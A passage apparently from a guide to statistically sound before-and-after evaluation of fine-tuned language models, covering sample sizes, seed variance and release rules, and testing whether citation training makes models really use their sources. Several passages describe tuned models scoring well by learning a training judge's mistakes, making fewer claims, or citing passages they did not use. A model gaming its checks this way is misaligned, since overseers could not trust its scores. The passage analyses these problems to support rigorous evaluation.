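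Comparing two runs of the starting model checks the whole procedure. Jerry Kaplan (2026; not the Kaplan of the forgetting experiments) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a study of how fine-tuning shifts a model's behaviour. Two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on 180 prompts, and the 95% intervals excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which is what chance would produce. Scores for the unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between server sessions, so it is safest to run the starting and tuned models side by side.

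### How many questions

The number of questions should come from the smallest change worth detecting. For yes-or-no verdicts, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n ≈ 7.85 · (d − δ²) / δ²,

where δ is the change and d is the share of questions whose verdict differs between the models. The 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change at the 5% level. In the worked example d is 0.124, so detecting a 3-point change takes about 1,070 questions and detecting a 2-point change takes about 2,430. With 500 questions, the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time is 4.4 points. The 3.6-point rise is smaller than that, and small tests tend to overstate the changes they find significant, so a repeat with new questions might well show a smaller rise.

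Nobody knows d before running the tuned model. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of one model's score. For the example, this rule gives 1.8 points, which is close enough for planning to the 1.6 calculated from the answers.

Asking each question several times also makes the comparison more precise. The evaluator averages the verdicts on each model's answers to a question, then compares the models' averages using the ordinary standard error of the paired differences instead of McNemar's test. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. Wang reports a larger gain on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where pairing and averaging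 together lower the difference needed for significance from about 11 points to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so it isn't clear that repeated answers help as much with citation scores.

Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is not a good substitute. Miller shows that it can change the average score and even make the results noisier, because the model starts always getting right a question it used to get right 60% of the time. The test should use the temperature that users will get.

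A different judge or a reworded prompt would shift the score, and adding questions doesn't reduce that uncertainty. Simulations in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) show that ordinary confidence intervals miss the true value more often as questions are added, because the intervals narrow around a score that is slightly off. Repeating the comparison with a second reasonable prompt gives some idea of how far off the score might be.

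### Variation between training runs

All the intervals so far concern one tuned model. They are enough to decide whether to release that model, but not to say that the training data or method causes hallucination, because training the same model again on the same data can give a different result. The random seed sets the order of the examples and the initial values of any adapter, and both can affect the result.

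Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and spent weeks interpreting small differences between training sets. They then retrained one configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points and a range larger than any effect of data or method they had measured. The run that scored 68.7 failed to give its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others, so it seems to have had a specific problem, not just a small random drop in score.

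Some fine-tuning recipes give much more stable results than others, and a single run can't show how stable a recipe is. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), three runs of ordinary LoRA training scored 52.2%, 52.2% and 52.0% on trivia questions, while four runs of a more elaborate method ranged from 66.5% to 69.9%. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports much larger differences among three runs of Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. One run lost no accuracy, one lost 11% and one collapsed.

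Fixing the seed doesn't eliminate variation between fine-tuning runs. In *AQLoRA* (2026), three runs with the same seed varied as much as six runs with different seeds, because calculations on graphics processors don't always happen in the same order. A team that wants to reproduce its results needs to keep the trained weights as well as the seed.

The number of runs depends on their standard deviation σ and the effect Δ that the team wants to detect. For comparing two training methods, Kirouane and Petrocheilos use

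runs per method ≈ 2 · [(1.96 + 1.28) · σ/Δ]²,

which gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect. With their σ of 4.4 points, an effect of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs per method and one of 3.2 points takes about 40. They couldn't afford either. A before-and-after test needs about half as many, because the starting model is fixed and only the tuned model varies, but 20 runs is still beyond most small teams.

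Three runs are a sensible minimum, mainly because they may reveal an unstable recipe, but they give a poor estimate of the average effect. The 95% margin for the average is about 2.5 standard deviations with three runs and 1.2 with five. These margins cover only the variation between runs on one set of questions, and the choice of questions adds more uncertainty. Comparing a single run of each method is the usual practice, but a bad one. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (Alderete, Betageri and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which such comparisons missed three in four real improvements and found a false one about one time in ten. The report should give every run's result, including the failures, and explain how the team chose the one it plans to release.

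### Several scores at once

An evaluation like this produces at least six scores. If nothing had changed and the scores were independent, six tests at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. Holm's method guards against this. The evaluator sorts the k p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. If the hallucination rate in the worked example were one of six scores and its p-value of 0.02 were the smallest, the threshold would be 0.0083 and the rise would no longer be significant.

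Correcting for multiple comparisons often changes conclusions. In Chaganti's study of passage length, the gain from longer passages seemed larger for the correct papers than for retrieved ones (p = 0.04), but the difference was not significant after Holm's correction, and Chaganti reports it only as suggestive. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions. After correction for all 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so he could not run a paired analysis, which might have confirmed more of the gaps.

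Choosing one main score before the test is the simplest way to avoid a harsh correction. For a long list of exploratory comparisons, such as error rates by topic, the Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict correction that limits the expected share of false findings among those declared significant. Any correction must count all the comparisons made, including unreported ones.

Averaging all the scores into one can hide changes in individual behaviours. In a preliminary test by Jerry Kaplan, harmful training data left the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour unchanged, although two of them had clearly shifted. When Kaplan retested those two with new questions, the drop in one shrank from about 18 points to 12. Some shrinkage is normal when researchers select a score because it moved, and new questions let them measure it.

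Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes real harm easier to miss. A different question is better when the aim is to rule out harm.

### "No significant change" and "not worse"

A small test can easily miss a real deterioration, so finding no significant change doesn't show that a tuned model is acceptable. To show that, the evaluator has to set a margin, the largest tolerable deterioration, and show that the true change is probably below it. The usual method is to compute a 90% confidence interval for the change and check that its worse end lies inside the margin. This gives at most a 5% chance of passing a model whose true deterioration is as large as the margin. Showing that two models are equivalent, as Alderete and colleagues did for two training methods, requires both ends to lie inside the margin.

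These invented results all use a margin of 2 points for the rise in hallucinated answers:

| Questions | Newly hallucinated | Newly sound | Change (90% interval) | Significant change at 5%? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 0.0 (−6.6 to +6.6) | No | No |
| 500 | 40 | 22 | +3.6 (+1.0 to +6.2) | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 130 | 124 | +0.3 (−1.0 to +1.6) | No | Yes |
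| 10,000 | 660 | 580 | +0.8 (+0.2 to +1.4) | Yes | Yes |

The first test showed no change at all, but it can't rule out a rise of 6 points. The last showed a real but tolerable deterioration. If a tuned model is truly no worse and 12.4% of verdicts change, giving it an 80% chance of passing takes about 1,900 questions with a 2-point margin, or about 850 with a 3-point margin.

A team has to set the margin before it sees the results, because it could later choose one that makes almost any result acceptable. Chaganti found that support was about equal for correct and retrieved papers at 1,500 characters, with a 95% interval of −5 to +5 points for the difference. That is decent evidence against a large difference, but the interval is too wide to meet a margin of 2 points. The right margin depends on what the fine-tuning improves. A team might accept two more wrong answers per hundred in exchange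 for much better citations, but none for a friendlier tone.

### Tracking checkpoints

Testing only the final model can miss what happened during training. A team that repeated Kaplan and colleagues' forgetting experiments but first tested after the fifth epoch would see that the model had lost old facts, but would miss the earlier checkpoint that avoided most of that loss. A reasonable schedule is to test before training starts, several times in each of the first two epochs, and once per epoch after that.

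The most useful chart has training steps along the bottom and two lines, one for accuracy on the taught facts and one for accuracy on known facts that are absent from the training data:

| Taught facts | Held-out facts | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Rising | The model is learning the answer format |
| Rising | Steady | It is learning new facts without losing old ones |
| Rising | Falling | New facts are displacing or disturbing old ones |
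| Flat | Falling | Something else is wrong, such as a learning rate that is too high |

The report should give the change in the final model's scores relative to both the starting model and the best checkpoint, as Kaplan and colleagues did for their Alpaca run.

A checkpoint looks better than it is when its reported score comes from the same questions used to select it. If ten checkpoints were equally good and each score had an independent random error of 1 point, the highest score would overstate the true value by about 1.5 points on average. According to Alderete and colleagues, a 2022 review found that this mistake explained earlier reports that small adapters match full fine-tuning. Researchers should therefore choose the checkpoint using one set of questions and publish its score on another set that nobody has used until then.

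A smooth curve does not prove a real change, either. Wang points out that every checkpoint answers the same questions, so the fluctuations in the curve leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise from other sources. In a comparison of two training runs on 500 programming tasks, averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. Averaging is less suitable for finding a peak, which it would flatten.

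### A specimen record and release rule

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, recommends recording the model version, the provider, the version of the code and all settings, and keeping the full logs of both the model and the judge. It also treats preregistration as best practice. A record for one fine-tuning run might look like this. **Every name and number in it is invented.**

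| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting model | Example-3B-Instruct, file hash a41f |
| Tuned model | LoRA rank 16, 6,000 examples, step 400 of 750, file hash 9c07 |
| Training runs | Three; this is the first, chosen before testing |
| Questions | Frozen on 2 March, before training |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.7, reasoning off, one answer per question |
| Judge | Example-Judge 2.1, prompt version 4, same for both models |
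| Human labels | 400 statements from each model |
| Code | Version e52b |

The reasoning setting needs its own entry if the model has one. Jerry Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it harmful, and measured how often the model declined to seek power or resources it didn't need. With reasoning on, the rate was 1 percentage point lower than for a copy trained only on good advice; with reasoning off, it was 30 points lower. Nobody has shown the same for hallucination, but a team that tests in one mode and deploys in the other could miss a similar difference.

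The team wrote its release rule on the same day that it froze the questions:

1. Citation recall must rise, with the whole 90% interval above zero.
2. For each score with a limit, the worse end of the 90% interval must stay within that limit.
3. If claims per answer change by more than 20%, someone must read 50 answers from each model before any decision.
4. An inconclusive result counts as a failure. The team may retest once, on new questions, and must fix their number beforehand.

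Rule 2 needs no correction for testing several scores, because the model must pass every check and an extra check can only make release harder. Rule 3 is needed because a model can lower its error count by making fewer claims, as one of Li and Liu's models did. Rule 4 stops the team from adding questions until the result happens to pass.

| Score | Starting | Tuned | Change (90% interval) | Limit | Passed? |
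|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book answers that are wrong (2,000 questions) | 24.0% | 24.9% | +0.9 (−0.4 to +2.2) | Rise of 2 | No |
| Abstention on the same questions | 15.0% | 12.1% | −2.9 (−3.9 to −1.9) | Rise of 3 | Yes |
| Abstention on 500 unanswerable questions | 62.0% | 60.4% | −1.6 (−4.5 to +1.3) | Fall of 5 | Yes |
| Answers with a fabricated citation (500 requests for sources) | 41.0% | 36.4% | −4.6 (−9.1 to −0.1) | Rise of 2 | Yes |
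| Answers with any citation (same requests) | 81.0% | 80.2% | −0.8 (−2.6 to +1.0) | None | |
| Citation recall (600 grounded questions) | 58.0% | 66.5% | +8.5 (+4.0 to +13.0) | Must rise | Yes |
| Citation precision | 63.2% | 68.0% | +4.8 (+0.3 to +9.3) | Fall of 3 | Yes |
| Coverage of expected facts | 47.5% | 46.3% | −1.2 (−4.0 to +1.6) | Fall of 5 | Yes |
| Claims per grounded answer | 11.2 | 10.4 | −0.8 (−1.1 to −0.5) | 20% either way | Yes |

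The intervals for citation recall and precision are wide because they include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. The tuned model cites better and fabricates less, and its rise in wrong closed-book answers isn't statistically significant (129 answers became wrong and 111 stopped being wrong, p ≈ 0.25). This rule still blocks its release because the true rise could be slightly more than 2 points, although many teams would release a model with these results. If the true rise is 0.9 points, the model would need a retest with about 6,100 new questions to have an 80% chance of passing, so it may be cheaper to retrain it with a method that protects what it already knows.

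## Telling better citing from a higher citation score

Training a small model to cite usually raises its citation scores, which can happen for several reasons. The model may choose better sources for its claims. It may simply have started citing, or it may have learned to write statements that the judge tends to pass. Even when support has improved, the model may not have taken its claims from the passages it cites.

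### How small models learn to cite

In the simplest method, imitation, a larger model writes answers with citations, software discards the poor ones, and the small model trains on the rest. In *A3*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 31,823 questions and answers about Wikipedia passages. They scored the citations with ALCE's formulas, using TRUE's entailment model as the judge, and kept the 13,225 examples with a citation F1 of at least 0.9. They also added irrelevant passages to the prompts to teach the small model to ignore them.

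Preference pairs teach the model which of two answers cites better. The A3 team made the worse answer by adding, removing or changing citations in the good one, or by having a model answer from irrelevant passages alone. They then trained the small model on the pairs with DPO. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes FRONT, a method in which the model copies out supporting quotations before it writes the answer. Each FRONT pair contrasts a good answer with a weaker model's answer, which often doesn't fit the quotations.

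A third method rewards the model for its own answers. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, gave LLaMA-2-7B a reward of 0.2 for each sentence that its cited passages supported, according to TRUE's model, and −0.2 for each sentence they didn't. The model also gained or lost 0.2 for each citation, depending on whether it helped, and for each expected fact, depending on whether the answer included it. The model first learned to imitate ChatGPT's answers, then trained on its own highest-scoring answers, and finally trained by reinforcement learning.

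*C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) changed the model itself by replacing the vector for each citation mark with the average of the word vectors in the passage it points to. A mark such as [2] therefore carries some of the passage's meaning, and the model picks a citation by comparing its internal state with these averages.

### What the gains consist of

The table gives three percentages for each method: one for the model with prompting alone, one after plain fine-tuning on example answers, and one after the full method. ASQA has ambiguous factual questions, and ELI5 has open-ended questions from a Reddit forum.

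| Method and model | Citation recall, ASQA | Citation recall, ELI5 | Expected claims covered, ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained rewards, LLaMA-2-7B | 14.1 → 74.8 → 77.8 | 14.4 → 49.7 → 60.9 | 7.8 → 12.0 → 11.5 |
| FRONT, LLaMA-2-7B | 17.2 → 67.7 → 77.7 | 3.9 → 42.3 → 58.6 | 4.5 → 9.6 → 9.2 |
| A3, Mistral-7B | 0.7 → 76.8 → 84.4 | 1.4 → 37.6 → 60.7 | 3.8 → 8.6 → 6.0 |
| C2-Cite, Llama3-8B | 55.9 → 46.9 → 74.4 | 35.5 → 25.4 → 53.9 | 9.2 → 9.0 → 10.7 |

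In the first three rows, much of the rise comes from models that hardly cited anything before fine-tuning. LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B are base models, and a statement without a citation scores zero for recall. The chat version of LLaMA-2-7B is a fairer starting point because it is closer to what a team would otherwise use. With prompting alone, its citation F1 on ASQA was 53.7, compared with 17.6 for the base model and 73.6 for FRONT. The gain is therefore 56 points over the base model but only 20 over the chat model.

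Llama3-8B was already instruction-tuned, and plain fine-tuning made its citations worse. The training data may be the cause, since the answers came from a synthetic set about science, but the result shows that training a model to imitate cited answers doesn't guarantee better citations.

Better support didn't always bring better answers either. A3's preference stage raised citation recall on ELI5 by 23 points, but the share of expected claims in the answers fell from 8.6% to 6.0%. The same stage raised accuracy on PopQA's short questions from 47.2% to 52.8%, so it didn't make answers worse on every dataset. When Yu and colleagues trained C2-Cite on successively better versions of its data, its citation F1 on questions with lists of answers rose from 18.5 to 29.6, but correctness fell from 16.6% to 13.8%. In a separate comparison, a model fine-tuned on answers with citations was less often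 correct than one fine-tuned on data without them. Yu and colleagues suggest that citation marks disrupt patterns from pre-training, but they didn't test this. C2-Cite still improved correctness on average across three sets of questions.

A reward for correctness offers some protection. When Huang, Hu and colleagues removed it, citation recall on ELI5 rose from 61.3% to 62.9%, but coverage of the expected claims fell from 11.9% to 11.2%. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a stronger safeguard for search agents, which gives the citation reward only when the final answer is right.

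Higher citation support doesn't mean that more claims are true. Huang, Hu and colleagues also tested their model on questions that experts had written in their own fields. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, the share of supported sentences rose from 51.3% to 66.1%, but the share of claims that counted as factual under FActScore barely changed, from 83.5% to 83.8%.

### One judge for training and testing

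A judge that has helped to train a model is a poor judge of the result. Suppose the sources truly support 60% of the statements in a set of candidate training answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.80. Out of every 100 statements it passes 62, made up of 54 supported ones and 8 unsupported ones. Keeping only those 62 raises the true rate of support to 87%. If a model learned to write exactly the kinds of statement that passed, the scores would be:

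| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True support | 60% | 87% | 27 points |
| Judge used in training | 62% | 100% | 38 points |
| Second judge, equally accurate | 62% | 81% | 19 points |

The training judge overstates the gain because the model has learned the judge's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. The second judge understates the gain, but the Rogan–Gladen correction adjusts its 81% to the true value, 87%. The same correction fails for the training judge, turning 100% into an impossible 114% when it uses the error rates from before training. No real model imitates a filter this perfectly, so the distortion is usually smaller.

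The example also assumes that the two judges make unrelated mistakes. Judges from different families can share a weakness, such as the preference for overlapping wording that Godbole and Jia found. This matters because training to cite can encourage copying, and Huang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their model kept closer to the wording of its passages after training. A full remedy therefore requires both a second judge from another family and human labels on answers from the starting and tuned models.

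All four projects used TRUE's model for their main citation scores, and none applied the full remedy:

| Method | Judge used in training | Other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained rewards | TRUE's model, as the reward | People read 30 answers to classify citation errors |
| FRONT | A classifier trained on human labels, as a filter | A second automatic measure on ELI5; people checked the quotations |
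| A3 | TRUE's model, as a filter | A second filter; people rated 100 training examples |
| C2-Cite | None in the training objective | None reported |

FRONT came closest to telling better citing from a higher citation score. Its filter and its main judge were different models, and QAFactEval, a measure based on question answering, also favoured the full method over a version without the preference stage. The human reviewers found that 86% to 94% of the model's quotations came from the documents it named, but they didn't judge whether the final statements had support.

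The A3 team ran a useful partial test on Llama-3.1-8B. They filtered the training examples once with TRUE's model and again with a different entailment model. In the best set-up, TRUE's model gave the two versions a citation recall of 81.5% and 81.0%. If the small model had mainly learned the weaknesses of TRUE's model, the second version should have scored clearly lower. The test covers only the imitation stage, and both filters are entailment models, so they may share weaknesses. The human ratings are less reassuring, because reviewers found sufficient support in only 78% of the training examples, although the filter was supposed to keep only well-cited ones.

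The hand check of the model trained with fine-grained rewards also found errors that the rewards were meant to prevent. The published percentages work out to 19 citation errors, and in 12 of them the model had misread its passages. Nobody did the same count before training, so the check can't show how much the rewards helped.

Some newer methods train without a support judge, so the judge stays independent for the test. *GenProve* (2026) rewards a model for matching the sources in a reference answer. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that a published author cited. *Progressive Training for Explainable Citation-Grounded Dialogue* (2026) uses a rule-based reward whose heaviest penalty is for citing a passage number that doesn't exist. These rewards have limits, since a reference may list only one of several good sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) instead rewards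 a model according to a prompted language model's ratings of support, so a test of its citations needs a different judge.

### A correct citation and the passage the model used

An independent judge can establish that a source supports a claim, but not that the source led the model to make the claim, which Wallat and colleagues also require of a faithful citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) calls this causal link a "critical, unverified assumption". Training a model to match claims with passages doesn't establish the link either, because the model can earn the same reward by making a claim first and then picking a passage that matches it.

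The way to test for a causal link is to edit the passages and run the question again. Suppose a model writes that George Harrison's "Wonderwall Music" came out in November 1968, and cites passage 2. The evaluator keeps the prompt and decoding settings fixed and makes one edit at a time:

1. **Remove the cited passage.** Put a neutral passage of similar length in its place, so that the numbering stays the same.
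2. **Change the fact.** Replace 1968 with 1967 everywhere in passage 2.
3. **Plant matching words.** Add a few words from the claim to an irrelevant passage, and leave passage 2 alone.

| Edit | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The claim disappears | The claim depended on the passage |
| Remove | The claim stays, with no source left for it | The model can answer from memory |
| Change | The model writes 1967 and cites passage 2 | The date came from the passage |
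| Change | The model writes 1968 and still cites passage 2 | The citation doesn't show where the date came from |
| Plant | The citation moves to the irrelevant passage | The citation follows wording |

If two passages give the date, removing one may not change the answer even though the model used it. The evaluator can remove both, or use a method such as ContextCite, which removes many random combinations of parts of the context and estimates each part's effect. Removing a passage may also shift the probabilities behind the answer without changing the answer itself, so an unchanged answer doesn't prove that the passage had no effect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) notes that removal measures a passage's total effect, including any change in how the model attends to the other passages.

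Changing a fact in the passage raises a different problem. A model that took 1968 from the original passage may rely on memory when the altered date, 1967, conflicts with what it learned in training. Wallat and colleagues count that as consistent with a faithful citation, provided the model stops citing the altered passage for the old claim.

A test that plants words in a passage needs a control run without them. When Khan and Bhuyan planted words in a passage that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already cited for another sentence, the answer cited that passage somewhere 79% to 90% of the time. This doesn't show that planting attracts citations, because the rate was 100% without the planted words, since they had chosen passages that the answer already cited. The better measure is whether the citation moves for the particular claim the words came from.

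### What these tests have found in tuned models

Khan and Bhuyan also ran the planting test on three search agents that other teams had trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The agents' rewards were for correct answers, with some credit for search steps in the case of R-Search, and none was for citing. These are the percentages of citations that moved to an uncited passage after planting:

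| Model | NQ | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

R-Search's 3-point rise on RAGTruth was the only statistically significant difference from the starting model after correction. The study could reliably detect changes of about 7 points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. The researchers switched off the agents' searching and gave them five passages instead, which may have changed how the agents behaved.

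The finding that rewarding answers does little for citations fits with *MCite-RL* (2026), where citation precision rose only slightly and soon levelled off without a citation reward. But the finding doesn't show what training a model to cite would do. The published evaluations of FRONT, A3, C2-Cite and fine-grained rewards focus on support and correctness, so their large gains don't answer that question either. Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test as a penalty during training, and SelfCite already uses removal as a reward. A test used as a reward has the same problem as a judge used as one, so the evaluator should use a different edit for the final comparison.

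*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) applied the removal test to an ordinary small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The system removes each of ten passages in turn and measures how much the answer's wording and citations change. It labels a cited passage "used" if removing it has a large effect and a "hallucinated citation" if the effect is small, even though the source exists and may support the claim. It labels uncited passages either "uncited influential" or "low influence".

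In their worked example, the model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, and cited the right two documents. The removal test labelled only one of those documents as used and seven uncited passages as influential. This is weak evidence that the uncited passages shaped the answer, because the threshold is normally the median effect, so at least half of the passages count as influential however little they matter. The average effect was also 0.97 out of 1, which suggests that removing almost any passage changed the wording of the whole answer. Checking whether the answer about nationality changed would be more informative.

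Faizan and Alharthi turned off the removal test for their full run of 7,405 questions because it needs about eleven runs per question. Their main figures, 71.6% for citing the expected documents and 53.5% for answering correctly, therefore don't show which passages the model used. A before-and-after comparison could use the test on a few hundred questions.

### Citations attached afterwards

Some systems write the answer first and add citations afterwards. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared four such methods with four that write citations along with the answer, nearly all using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On ALCE's questions, the most advanced method that added citations afterwards found 75% of the reference citations, against 37% for its counterpart that cited while writing. Across all methods and datasets, human reviewers found every claim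 supported in 78% of answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of answers with citations written along the way. Saxena and colleagues recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

Huang, Feng and colleagues found the opposite with ChatGPT. On ELI5, its citation F1 was 48.2 when it wrote the citations with the answer and 14.6 when software attached them later. But the later citations came from the simple method that Gao and colleagues had tried, in which ChatGPT answers without passages and software attaches the closest matching passage. Saxena and colleagues' advanced method retrieves evidence repeatedly and verifies it, so the quality of the search and checking probably matters more than when the citations are added. ChatGPT's answers without passages covered more of the expected claims, 18.8% against 12.5%, so which method scores higher depends on what the test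 measures.

Citations attached by separate software can't show which sources the model used, and Wallat and colleagues call such citations unfaithful by design. They can still help in a before-and-after test. If the same software attaches citations to both models' answers, a rise in support means that the tuned model's claims are easier to support from the available documents. The rise doesn't measure the model's own ability to choose sources. Citations that the model writes itself do test that ability, but only the edits above can test whether the model used the sources it cited.

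### Whether readers need more than support

Arguably, readers need only correct support. Someone who opens the source and finds the claim there has a reason to believe it, however the model produced it. People also look up references for things they already know, and nobody considers those references dishonest. The "according to" test is consistent with this view because it compares the claim with the source, regardless of how the claim arose. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a related objection to their own test, which is that citing a passage containing the planted words could count as obeying the instruction to answer from the passages.

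That objection doesn't apply to every citation that moves. In the Heath Ledger example, the planted words were "Heath Ledger plays the", which don't support the claim that he played the Joker in the film. Even a reader who cared only about support would reject the new citation.

The stronger argument for testing whether a model uses the passages it cites is that documents change. Suppose a company shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 and updates the page that its assistant reads. A model that answered from memory while citing that page would have had perfect support before the update, but could still say 30 days afterward. Changing a fact in a test passage reveals this risk before the real page changes. Testing use also matters when readers can't easily check support, as with long legal or medical documents, because they may take a citation as a sign that the model consulted the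 source. If the documents are fixed and readers do check them, a team can reasonably focus on measuring support.
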